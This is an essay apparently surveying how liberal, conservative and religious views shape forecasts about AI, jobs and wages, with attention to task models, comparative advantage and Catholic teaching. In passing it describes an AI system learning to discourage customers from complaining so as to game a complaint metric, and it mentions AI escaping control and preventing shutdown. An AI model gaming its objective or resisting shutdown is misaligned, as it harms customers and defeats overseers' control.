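The liberal view of people as adaptable makes augmentation seem likely. When a machine takes over part of someone's work, the worker can learn something else, employers can offer new contracts, and legislators can fix what goes wrong. But even if people adapt and look for new work, they will find it only if someone wants to pay for it.

### Lost tasks and new ones

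Economists usually study demand for labor with a task model, the best known of which is Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's. They treat production as a set of tasks and assume that firms assign each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation then has two opposing effects on wages. The displacement effect takes tasks away from people and lowers labor's share of income. The productivity effect makes production cheaper, which raises output and the demand for tasks that people still do. New tasks that suit people also bring work back, and in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), this "reinstatement effect" always raises labor demand.

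An example with invented numbers shows how the effects combine. An economy produces $100 with ten tasks, each accounting for a tenth of spending. People do eight of them, so wages total $80. When machines take over two more tasks, labor's share falls to 60 percent, and output has to rise by a third for wages to total $80 again. If output rises by only 5 percent, wages total $63. If two of the machines' tasks then become obsolete and two new tasks for people replace them, labor's share returns to 80 percent and wages total $84.

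The optimistic forecast therefore depends heavily on the creation of new tasks, which has recently been weak. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slow employment growth in the three decades before their study to faster displacement of workers by automation, weaker reinstatement of workers through new tasks, and slower productivity growth. Their data predate the current AI boom and can't establish its effects, but they show that new tasks can appear more slowly than old ones disappear.

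Pay also depends on which tasks machines take over. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) illustrates this with two kinds of clerk. Accounting clerks lost the simpler parts of their job. The remaining work needed more expertise, so fewer people qualified for it and pay rose. Inventory clerks lost the expert parts, so more people could do the job and pay fell. The deskilling that many Marxists predict is thus one possible outcome under the task model.

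### The market-liberal case

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a much more confident forecast in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023). He expects intelligent machines to augment intelligent people and so raise productivity. Higher productivity would raise wages, higher wages would raise demand, and demand would create new supply, with no upper limit. He rejects a universal basic income because he thinks it would make people "zoo animals" kept by the state. The argument is market-liberal, although Andreessen calls techno-optimism a material philosophy, not a political one. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Tawil places him among "the excited" in the debate over AI and jobs, and Acemoglu, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor among "the patient".

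Andreessen's argument is weakest in its step from productivity to wages. Pay depends on what one more worker would add, and this can fall even as average output per worker rises sharply. If a factory that employed 100 people can make the same goods with one, output per worker has risen a hundredfold, but the owner may have no use for a second worker.

Andreessen also invokes Hayek's argument about knowledge. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Hayek described a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo ships would otherwise sail empty or half full. Such knowledge is local and soon out of date, so no central planner can collect it all. Prices let people act on it anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it without knowing whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for tin.

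The argument gives a market liberal good reason to doubt that a single AI could plan an economy. It gives less reason to expect that people will keep their jobs, because Hayek showed only that decisions should stay close to the knowledge they depend on. Thousands of AI agents, each watching one harbor and responding to prices, could meet that condition, which would keep the economy decentralized but put the shipper out of work. People would still know best what they want, so the economy would still need them as customers if they had money to spend.

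Markets also need institutions. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, quote Andreessen's description of AI as "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone" and criticize writers who expect AI to dissolve human institutions and leave only progress behind. Andreessen's forecast depends on institutions such as property, contract law and competition.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

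A better argument for continued human work comes from David Ricardo's theory of trade. Susskind (2025), in *What will remain for people to do*, imagines that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. He should still play football, because he would lose far more income by spending an hour knitting than a slower knitter would. Similarly, even if AI did everything better than people, it could be efficient to leave people the work where AI's advantage was smallest.

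Take an AI system and a person who can each write reports or software modules:

| | Reports per hour | Modules per hour | Modules given up per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the person writes reports for ten hours and the AI writes modules for one hour, they produce 10 reports and 100 modules. If they swap tasks, they produce 10 reports and only 20 modules. The person has the comparative advantage in reports, despite being ten times slower than the AI at writing them.

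But those ten hours of human work save only one hour of AI time. If an AI hour costs $1, an hour of the person's time is worth at most $0.10, since an employer who had to pay more would have the AI write the report. For the person to earn $20 an hour, an AI hour would have to cost $200. Comparative advantage assures the person a role but not a living wage, a distinction Susskind also draws. In practice, even the role is less secure, because hiring someone and checking their work can easily cost more than $0.10 an hour.

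The wage would be less bleak if everything people buy became as cheap as software. At these prices a module costs one cent, so a person who spends an hour on a report earns enough to buy ten modules, five times as many as they could have written in that hour. The wage would still be a problem for buying goods that AI can't make cheaply, such as land. If a data center operator would pay more for a plot than a worker can, the worker has to live elsewhere.

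### Slow adoption and human control

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow adoption, doubt that AI acting alone will come to do everything better than people equipped with AI. Narayanan develops the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a keynote to machine-learning researchers. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric power. It took 40 years to work out that they could move power to wherever they needed it and lay out the factory as an assembly line. Narayanan thinks the corresponding stage for AI will also take decades and has hardly begun, even in software engineering.

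Software also shows why speeding up one task a lot may speed up the whole job only a little. Narayanan divides the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. He estimates that coding was perhaps a third of the work. If AI made coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, an engineer would get 1.5 times as much done.

Unreliability also holds back automation. An AI agent with 70 percent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably at any of them. A firm can safely automate only in the first case, because it knows which tasks to hand over. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply, while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

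These are good reasons to expect delay, but they don't establish that people will remain necessary afterward. Narayanan points out that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and hired more tellers. But teller employment in the United States has since fallen as customers moved to online and mobile banking. After a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, he championed "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. Susskind says it is no longer clear that the person adds anything. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects don't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan partly allows for this by offering his framework only "unless and until" some future discontinuity.

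He also cares about who makes decisions. He expects knowledge workers to resemble crane operators, who leave the lifting to the machine but stay in control of it. He says that AI owning companies and hiring and firing people would already be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government, even if the AI were aligned, meaning that its goals matched human values. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, he and Kapoor write that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard.

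The greater difficulty may be that people give up control voluntarily. Narayanan warns researchers against the "black-box temptation" to let an agent do a job without following what it does. Firms face the same temptation, and those that resist it may lose customers to cheaper rivals. Every contract could be voluntary, yet together they could gradually disempower the people who signed them. Market liberals have trouble describing this as a loss of freedom because nobody has been coerced. Narayanan's answer is policy and politics, which requires voters to act while they still have the power.

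### Replacement from the same economics

Restrepo, who helped build the task model, has also used it to forecast replacement. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts. An economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work grows too or becomes infinitely valuable, but it can grow indefinitely with a fixed amount of supplementary work.

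The distinction explains why Ricardo's division of labor eventually breaks down. In the example above, people could write all the reports while AI wrote all the modules. As computing power grew, AI would write more modules, but the number of reports would still be limited to what people could write. If the economy needed both to grow, reports would become more valuable until it was worth having AI write them too. People could still write reports, but the cost of having AI write one would then set their pay.

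In Restrepo's model, the wage for work that AI also does is

W = A × C

where C is the computing power needed to reproduce what the worker does and A is the value of what a unit of computing power produces. In the example, an hour of the person's work replaces a tenth of an AI hour worth $1, which gives the ten-cent limit again. Supplementary work that firms leave to people pays less than this limit, or they would automate it. Total output keeps growing with computing power but wages level off, so labor's share of income approaches zero.

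Readers have drawn optimistic conclusions from this. Fortune (2026) reports Restrepo's argument that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough, and the newsletter Faster, Please! says the paper describes a world that could be "surprisingly bright". Restrepo gives some grounds for them by proving that total wages would be at least as high as before. He imagines moving some workers to a zone without advanced AI, where they would produce as much as they used to earn. In an efficient economy, no such move can raise total output, so the workers must already add at least that much outside the zone. In a competitive market, their pay equals what they add.

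The proof covers workers as a group, so some of them could still lose badly. It also assumes that only computing power and human skill are scarce. If the zone needs land, it has to bid against the AI economy for it. Restrepo replies that people own the land too, so their combined income from wages and land would still rise, though this may be little help to those who own no land.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) show that wages depend strongly on the supply of tasks not yet automated. They break work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing each requires, with automation moving steadily up the ranking. Wages can rise forever if enough harder tasks always remain, but if there is a hardest task, AI eventually reaches it and wages collapse.

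They simulate several scenarios. If full automation arrives within 20 years, the economy grows much faster than under ordinary progress, but wages collapse before the last task is automated. If it arrives within five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages fall at first, then recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up and labor is scarce again. A forecaster therefore could not tell from a fall in wages which scenario had begun.

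Korinek and Suh also challenge the idea that new tasks will protect workers from automation. The seemingly new occupation of writing instructions for AI systems consists of defining a goal, drafting text, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did before. If AI can do each of these tasks and combine them, a new combination gives people no lasting advantage.

### The premise that decides

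The optimistic and pessimistic forecasts differ on whether there will always be enough valuable work that AI can't do for less than the cost of paying people a decent wage. Acemoglu and Restrepo's hopeful case depends on new tasks continuing to provide such work. Narayanan expects plenty of it for decades, while under Restrepo's two premises it eventually disappears.

Korinek and Suh argue for a limit by noting that the human brain has finite computing capacity. If there is a limit, machines could in principle match all human work, but doing so might stay expensive for a long time. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 calculations per second for a brain and, from early-2023 data, about 10^21 for all the world's computers. By these estimates, the world's computers equal only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Even with the growth since then, computing would be too scarce to replace most workers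 soon if AI needed as much of it as a brain does, but AI often needs far less. Korinek and Suh note that a computer can do an addition in one operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions.

People could also choose to keep work for themselves. Korinek and Suh call the jobs of priests, judges and lawmakers "nostalgic" if society reserves them for humans after machines can do them, and they find that enough such jobs could keep wages rising. Susskind describes a Kantian argument for reserving these jobs, that a machine can copy moral judgment but not exercise it. He adds that this argument holds up only for people who would insist on a human judge however much better the AI's verdicts became. Anyone who also cares about the quality of the verdicts might come to accept an AI judge.

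Liberal beliefs about the person enter the forecast mainly through such choices. We can't tell from the economics alone that an economist is a liberal. Korinek and Suh's model contains a representative agent who "makes no interesting economic decisions", which is very different from the person Locke, Kant and Mill had in mind. Restrepo assumes competitive markets to bring out the main economic forces, but that doesn't amount to endorsing such markets. In the 1930s, the socialist economist Oskar Lange used standard price theory to defend a planned economy against Hayek and other critics. To learn an economist's politics, we would have to ask them or look at what they say people are owed.

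### A new social contract

Restrepo suggests that if most income goes to the owners of computing power, governments could tax them and pay everyone a universal income, or treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and distribute its returns.

Locke offers some support for the comparison with land. He allowed people to claim common land if they left "enough, and as good" for others. An egalitarian could argue on similar grounds that AI companies owe something back to the millions of people whose writing they train their models on. A market liberal could answer that the writing is still there for everyone and that investors paid for the data centers. Rawls's test favors the egalitarian. People who didn't know whether they would own chips or only their labor would be unlikely to accept rules that gave nearly everything to the chip owners.

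The other option is to slow automation. Korinek and Suh calculate that a government could hold AI back just enough to keep wages growing exponentially, but the country would eventually forgo almost all the output it could have had. Producing the output and sharing it would usually make more sense, if citizens could trust the government to keep sharing it. A minimum wage wouldn't solve the problem, since employers would use AI for any work worth less than the minimum.

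Because the scenarios differ so much, Korinek argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) for policy that can adapt. One example would be a dividend that rises as labor's share of income falls. It would cost little for decades if Narayanan is right, and would grow with the need if Restrepo is right. Andreessen would object that people are meant to be productive. Restrepo shares part of this worry and writes that work has given people the sense that others would miss them if they stopped. A dividend can't replace that. Mill would have wanted people to use the free time to develop themselves, but a liberal state can't tell them how to do it.

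## What do conservatives expect, and why is the right divided?

Where liberals start from a person who chooses how to live, conservatives in the tradition of the statesman Edmund Burke think people inherit a way of life, because family, place and custom form them before they can choose anything. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Burke was afraid to let people live on their "private stock of reason", which he suspected was small, and thought they would do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". He therefore defended prejudice, by which he meant inherited judgments that people trust without working out the reasons for them.

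The philosopher Michael Oakeshott explained why so much of this inheritance stays unspoken. In "Rationalism in Politics" (1947), he separated technical knowledge, which people can write down as rules, from practical knowledge, which they show only in what they do. In Oakeshott's examples, given in Falck's *Romanticism in Politics*, a person can learn a driving manual or cookery book by heart and still drive or cook badly. *The Roots of Conservatism* quotes his view that people can acquire practical knowledge only "by apprenticeship to a master".

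As FEE explains it, he argues that rules can't contain their own correct interpretation. If a recipe tells a cook to simmer a sauce until it thickens, she still has to judge what counts as thick. A second rule could define thickness, but she would have to interpret that one too, and so on without end. At some point she has to recognize a thick sauce when she sees it. Hayek's shipper had a different kind of knowledge, since he could tell a rival in one sentence which ship would sail half empty.

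### Jobs that depend on unspoken knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made a similar point in 1966, writing that "we can know more than we can tell". His first example, as *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recounts, was the human face. A witness who can't describe a suspect can still build a likeness from a police kit of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines, because she can tell when a drawing matches the face she remembers.

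In 2014 the labor economist David Autor used "Polanyi's paradox" to predict which jobs would resist automation. Programmers generally had to write out every step of a task before a computer could do it. Bookkeepers and filing clerks follow procedures they can state, so software could take over much of their work, but nobody can state all the steps for persuading a client or cleaning a cluttered hotel room. Autor therefore expected computers to eliminate many middle-income office and factory jobs, while professional jobs and manual service jobs survived. An earlier article in The American Conservative applied the same reasoning to janitors and home health aides, whose jobs would be safe but badly paid because many people can do them.

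Autor already knew that machine learning might get around the problem, and to a large extent it has. Developers show a system many examples and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match them, without stating the steps. Phones now recognize faces, Polanyi's first example. Oakeshott was right that rules alone don't produce skill and that a learner has to practice on cases. But training on examples is a kind of practice, and his argument doesn't show that only people can learn by practicing.

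*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can also put unspoken knowledge into words. It used real math lessons in which a child makes a mistake, such as answering 99 when asked for 6 × 9 + 2. Novice tutors had replied to each mistake, and experts had written what they would have said instead. The language model GPT-4o used these replies to write out the steps the experts seemed to follow. The researchers then gave different guidance to groups of about 90 people who had never tutored math. People given the model's steps wrote replies closer in quality to the experts' than people given steps that experts had described in interviews. GPT-4o also scored the replies, although the researchers compared its scores with those of experienced tutors. The scores measure how good a reply was, which may differ from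 what a child would learn from it.

The experiment supports Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell, but it weakens the forecast built on that claim, because the experts' behavior revealed some of what they could not explain. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that tacit knowledge cannot be written down as rules, and that language models are valuable because they capture it without rules. This is close to Oakeshott's premise but leads to the opposite forecast. The premise may be too strong, since written steps helped the novice tutors.

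If manual work is automated later than office work, tacit (unspoken) knowledge can't be the only reason, because lawyers and janitors both depend on it. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) still lists tacit knowledge as a barrier to automation but adds others, including how much data exists to learn from and how efficiently the human brain handles a task. The brain is very good at processing touch and bodily sensation but has no such advantage in summarizing long documents.

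For now, payroll records offer some support for the original prediction. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed several million American workers through June 2026. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and their employment grew faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge.

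The economists suggest that AI substitutes for what schools teach and complements what people learn on the job. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, which shrinks when they account for education. They also estimated an occupation's tacit knowledge largely from the experience and training it requires, but a job can require experience for other reasons.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer beginners, which is a serious problem if Oakeshott is right that people learn practical knowledge only by working beside a master. A profession that stops taking apprentices would then have no one to replace its experts when they retire. Each firm can save money by training fewer beginners and planning to hire experienced people from elsewhere, but if many firms do this, few experienced people will be left to hire. AI could then replace experts in 2045 partly because it kept today's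 beginners from becoming experts. The payroll data cover too few years to test this, and AI tutors like those in the math experiment might train beginners without a master.

### What learning from examples leaves to people

An AI system that learns from examples still needs those examples, and much local knowledge has never been recorded. A plumber may remember that the pipes in one street run behind the wrong wall. She keeps her advantage over the system only until somebody records what she knows, and firms already record a great deal.

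Responsibility is harder for AI to copy. A patient can sue a surgeon, and a medical board can take away her license, but neither can usefully punish a model. This protects human work only while laws or customers insist that a person be responsible, and one surgeon might end up responsible for a hundred machines. Trust protects human work less securely. People trust a family doctor partly because she has treated them for years, and they could come to trust software after years of good advice.

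*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* also argues that when AI produces a scientific result nobody grasps intuitively, people can check it but will find it hard to teach, extend or value. Scientists therefore still have the job of understanding such results, provided someone will pay for it.

Autor's expectations have changed. Autor (2022) described an "era of Artificial Intelligence uncertainty" in *The labor market impacts of technological change*. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports Autor's more hopeful argument that AI could let a larger group of workers with basic training make decisions now reserved for elite experts such as doctors and lawyers. A nurse who could diagnose more illnesses would gain from this, but a doctor whose pay depends on the scarcity of that skill might not.

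### Two forecasts from one view of human limits

A conservative who trusts inherited institutions can expect them to adjust to AI as they adjusted to earlier machines. When sparks from the first steam trains set fire to farmers' crops, judges adapted old rules about negligence and nuisance case by case, without a theory of the railway or any need to foresee the result.

But doubt about human reason can also lead to the opposite forecast. If people don't understand their own society well enough to redesign it, they may not understand a new kind of intelligence well enough to control it. Burke wrote in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* that society must often thwart people's inclinations, and that only "a power out of themselves" can do so. On that view, it would be foolish to expect an AI company to restrain itself while its rivals race ahead.

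The choice between the two forecasts depends largely on whether people will have time to learn from mistakes. Piecemeal adjustment works when people can survive their errors and have time to correct them. A spark burned one field, for example, and the courts had decades to respond. Those conditions would not hold for an AI that escaped control and prevented anyone from shutting it down. Even job losses can come too fast for people to adjust. Wladawsky-Berger reports Autor's view that occupational change usually takes a generation and is costly when it happens faster, as when more than a million American manufacturing jobs disappeared in the early 2000s.

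The historical record is also less reassuring than it looks, because a list of institutions that survived industrialization leaves out those that didn't. Courts survived, but craft guilds largely did not. Railways also didn't do judges' work for them. If judges sign whatever opinions software drafts, courts will still exist, but judges may lose the practical knowledge that made courts worth trusting.

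### Populists and the technology right

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, is the most prominent conservative politician to connect these ideas with AI. In a February 2026 interview in Compact, *We Must Bend AI to Serve the Good*, he mentions Burke and the American conservative Russell Kirk and calls people "limited creatures" who need one another because of their limits. He most fears that AI will become "a tool of replacement" instead of making workers more productive. He thinks that people without paid work lose their independence, and that a republic can't last without independent citizens.

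Hawley expects large job losses. At the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, he warned of "millions of Americans out of work", according to his Senate office's *ICYMI* (2025). UnHerd (2025) reports that he had truckers, cashiers and entry-level professionals in mind. Although he distrusts the technology companies' motives, part of his evidence was a technology chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could vanish within five years.

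Hawley's worry doesn't follow from the conservative theory of knowledge. If skilled work depends on knowledge that nobody can write down, machines should struggle to replace it, and he should be less worried. He uses human limits mainly to explain why work and mutual dependence matter, a view that doesn't depend on how capable machines become.

Hawley predicts that the elite who own AI will disempower other people unless Americans prevent it, which he thinks they still can. He told Compact that a good outcome would be "the product of a choice". In a June 2026 speech, excerpted in his office's *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026), he said that AI, left to itself, would "gather power into the fewest hands the world has ever seen". He asked Republicans to choose between being "the party of the boardroom" and "the party of the covenant". Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley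 rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026) reports that he also attacked AI companies at a Teamsters convention that month and backed several of the union's priorities.

Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, has a similar fear about jobs. He told Axios in May 2025 that AI would gut the entry-level office and technology jobs that people take in their twenties. Joe Allen, who covered transhumanism for Bannon's podcast *War Room*, also fears the machines themselves. In The Blaze's *The cyborg future is coming*, he defines transhumanism as the quest to use science and technology "to go beyond the human".

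In September 2026, Allen debated Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist who co-founded the data company Palantir. Gizmodo's *The Far Right Pivots to Hating Algorithmic Immigrants* reports that Allen called AI "the greater replacement", echoing the "great replacement" conspiracy theory about immigration, and said that "algorithmic immigrants" would take Americans' jobs or watch over them. Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate* quotes him as saying that these immigrants had already invaded other companies and were "out of control". Unlike Hawley, who worries about who controls AI, Allen talks as if nobody controls it.

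Some speakers at the 2025 conference also warned of a takeover. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference* argues that artificial superintelligence "would ruin everything", and appeals to listeners' respect for their ancestors and love of their nation. The talk shows how to put a takeover warning in conservative terms. But the speaker later asked readers how AI safety advocates could reach conservatives more effectively, so the talk is weak evidence that the audience already expected a takeover.

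The right's technology investors and the officials close to them are much more optimistic. Andreessen forecasts rising wages, and Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that AI would make people more productive and never replace them. When Hawley predicted the opposite that September, the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please! called his speech "thoroughly Down Wing", meaning hostile to progress.

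The disagreement about control sharpened in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for an industry-wide slowdown. Nicastro (2026) reports in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* that President Trump called AI risk a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Bannon headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington with Senator Bernie Sanders. Trump's answer is hard to reconcile with Burke, who doubted that any one person's reason was enough. The administration's main argument, though, is that America has to beat China.

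That argument appeals to conservatives who think rivals will build dangerous systems whatever America does, because American restraint would give those rivals an advantage. Someone who mainly fears the companies would see the race as deciding only which elite will rule. Semafor also describes a conflict between support for small government and populist demands for state action. Burke's principles don't resolve that conflict, because he thought liberties and restrictions vary with circumstances and "cannot be settled upon any abstract rule".

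Interests and alliances matter too. Palantir sells software to the government, and Hawley is courting union members. Ehrett (2026) argues in *The Tech–Trad Alliance* that technology companies now steer Trump's coalition and that social conservatives "have been taken for a ride".

### A conservative who sides with the left

In September 2026, Andrew Day, a senior editor at The American Conservative, made what he called an "embarrassing confession". He agreed with the liberal New York Times columnist Ezra Klein that AI deserves deep anxiety and government regulation. In *The Left Is Right About AI*, Day (2026) endorses Klein's argument that the physical world increasingly depends on digital systems, and that the AI agents operating in those systems don't act reliably. His main example is the "Hugging Face Incident", which was named after a company that hosts AI models, began that spring and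 lasted months. He thinks it turned a science-fiction scenario into an established fact.

Day agrees with people on the left like Klein, not with the writers who call language models autocomplete. Klein takes the systems' abilities seriously, which is why their unreliability worries him. A conservative who thinks AI is dangerously capable may therefore have more in common with Klein than some other people on the left do.

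Day describes his magazine's staff as united on economic nationalism, restricting immigration and opposing foreign wars, but divided on AI. Nicastro shares his view, while the executive director, Curt Mills, and several regular contributors don't. We can't judge from one small magazine how common such disagreements are. Day sees a right-wing consensus forming against "AI doomerism", and his embarrassment at agreeing with Klein suggests that conservatives already feel some pressure to join it.

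## What do religious traditions say a machine can and cannot become?

Many conservatives take their view of human limits partly from religion, and religious traditions also have views about what a machine could become. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a questioner can tell a person from a computer by exchanging typed messages with both. He then replied to objections, including a religious one.

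According to what Turing called the theological objection, thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and God has given souls to men and women but not to animals or machines, so no animal or machine can think. Turing rejected all of this but tried to answer in theological terms. The objection seemed to him to limit God's power. He argued that God could give an elephant a soul, perhaps along with a mutation that gave it a good enough brain, and could do the same for a machine. Engineers who built such a machine would usurp God's power no more than parents do by having children, since both would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

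The "heads in the sand" objection is that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't exist. Turing thought that people seldom said this so openly, but that most of us felt it because we like to believe humanity is superior. He suspected that this feeling made the theological argument popular, and that it was strongest in intellectuals because they value thinking most. His account is an early version of the charge that beliefs about people distort forecasts about machines. If he was right, people who want humanity to be superior would tend to underestimate machines.

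Turing offered only his own impression as evidence that the theological objection to thinking machines is popular because people want to believe humans are superior. Even if he was right about the motive, wanting a belief to be true doesn't make it false. Fear can also have the opposite effect, leading people who dread thinking machines to expect them too soon. Turing showed prejudice himself when he cited a "Moslem view that women have no souls", since the Quran promises paradise to believing men and women alike.

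Turing's theological reply shows at most that God could give a machine a soul, and he admitted that the rest was speculation. A follower of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who shaped much of Catholic philosophy, can deny even that possibility. Aquinas held that a soul is what makes a body one living thing, not something God adds to a finished body. On this view, a computer is an assembly of parts, so if it received a soul, it would stop being a computer and become a living creature. Turing accepted that God can't make one equal to two, and a Thomist could say that a computer with a soul is the same kind of contradiction.

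### What the Catholic Church teaches

In the encyclical *Laborem Exercens* (1981), a formal letter of papal teaching, John Paul II wrote that "only man works". He distinguished work in the objective sense, which covers techniques and products, from work in the subjective sense, which concerns the person doing it. He held that only a person can plan, decide and develop by working, so the person remains the subject of the work even in a modern factory, where the machine may seem to work while someone merely supervises. Marx had similarly contrasted the architect with the bee, but John Paul based his distinction on the belief that God made people in his image.

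Under this definition of work, a factory with no staff could produce shoes without any work taking place. John Paul didn't treat the definition as a forecast. He called technology an ally that could become almost an enemy, for example when it takes people's jobs or makes them slaves of the machine. He also wrote that analyzing the consequences of automation scientifically was not the Church's task.

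The Vatican's fullest account of artificial intelligence is *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from two of its departments that Pope Francis approved. AI researchers use "intelligence" to mean the ability to perform tasks, but the note uses it to mean a capacity of the whole person, body and soul. Following Aquinas, the note includes both step-by-step reasoning and the direct grasp of a truth. It adds that people also learn through living in a body, for example from an illness or a reconciliation. It concludes that AI can perform tasks but can't think, and that only people are moral agents, because only they choose freely and accept the consequences. According to a footnote, even an artificial general intelligence that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature".

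Pope Leo XIV has made AI a priority. In a *Message of the Holy Father* (2025) to AI developers, he traced the technology to the creative ability that God gave people. He devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial labor (*Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). In a July message, the Vatican (2026) listed "the loss of human agency in critical areas" among the concerns behind the new encyclical.

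In October 2026, Pope Leo told a meeting of AI researchers that machines are tools, not persons. *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he also insisted AI's future is not predetermined. *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (Wysocki, 2026) notes that he was discussing a pause long before the uproar over one that September. The idea of a pause assumes that people can still change AI's course.

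These Catholic statements contain both predictions and instructions:

| | Prediction | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| John Paul II, 1981 | Automation and other changes may put millions of skilled people out of work, at least for a time | Defend workers' dignity and rights |
| Vatican, 2025 | Human labor may lose its economic value, and people's control over AI may diminish | Use AI to assist human judgment, not replace it, and never let a machine choose to kill |
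| Leo XIV, 2026, as Associated Press reports | Much depends on what developers and political leaders choose | Give machines no legal status and no life-or-death decisions, and build institutions that can hold developers to account |

The Vatican's statement that "AI should assist, not replace" is an instruction, not a forecast. But two paragraphs earlier, the Vatican warns that AI is already eliminating jobs and that human labor could lose its value. Like the Marxists, it also forecasts that AI can deskill workers and leave them with rigid, repetitive tasks.

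Someone who calls AI a tool can still believe that it may escape human control. OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026) quotes Leo on warnings he had heard about autonomous weapons "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively". A weapon that nobody can govern is still a tool in his sense, because he uses the word to describe its moral status.

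### From "no soul" to "only a tool"

People could easily draw a more reassuring forecast from the same premises. They would argue that a machine has no soul, so it can't think or will anything. Without a will, the argument goes, it has no goals of its own, so it will do only what people direct, and people will stay in control.

A machine's lack of a soul does not limit how well it performs, how many workers it displaces or how much damage it does, so it is a mistake to infer its behavior from its nature. In Aquinas's view, a wolf has no rational soul, but it can still kill a shepherd. A chess program can beat a person without wanting to win, and translation software can take a translator's customers without understanding the text.

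An AI system can act in ways nobody chose, even when people set its goals. The Vatican writes that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them", but adds in the same paragraph that control may diminish as the systems learn more independently. Developers often train a model by scoring its answers, so it can learn something that scores well but isn't what they wanted. For example, a company might train a system to reduce the number of unresolved complaints, and the system might learn to do this by discouraging customers from complaining.

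Aquinas offers a better argument against AI rebellion than the claim that machines can't have goals. He thought that everything that acts does so toward some end, including things without minds. An arrow flies at a target because an archer aimed it. A Thomist can say that AI, like the arrow, gets its direction from someone else. It may do terrible harm, but it can't rebel, because it has no will. On this view, an AI disaster would be an accident or a crime, and investigators should look for the people who directed the system. This fits the Vatican's position that the "existential risk" some researchers describe demands serious attention, but that misuse by malicious people is more pressing.

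The reply is consistent and helps decide whom to blame. But it gives little reason to think a takeover is less likely, because systems directed toward the wrong goals could gain control without wanting anything. It may also be hard to identify who directed a system when thousands of people helped train it and none of them intended the result.

A bolder Thomist could make a testable forecast. Aquinas held that the intellect grasps what things are in general, such as what makes any triangle a triangle. He thought no bodily organ could do this, since physical things are always particular. If good judgment in unfamiliar situations depends on that kind of understanding, machines should keep failing at problems unlike the ones they trained on. This forecast becomes harder to defend each time a machine solves such a problem. A Thomist can always cite the Vatican's footnote and say that the machine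 only appears intelligent, but then the doctrine no longer predicts what machines will be able to do. The same thing happened with Emily Bender's argument about meaning.

### Evangelicals, golems and created power

American evangelicals have separated worth from ability more explicitly. In April 2019, the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention published "Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles", which dozens of evangelical leaders signed. The signers forecast that AI would far surpass people in many abilities. They also instructed people not to assign human worth or moral agency to any technology, and not to use AI as a reason to pursue lives of pure leisure, even if society became rich enough to allow it.

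People who hold the same view of the person can also be alarmed by AI. In May 2025, the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump in support of AI tools that cure diseases. They opposed building autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control.

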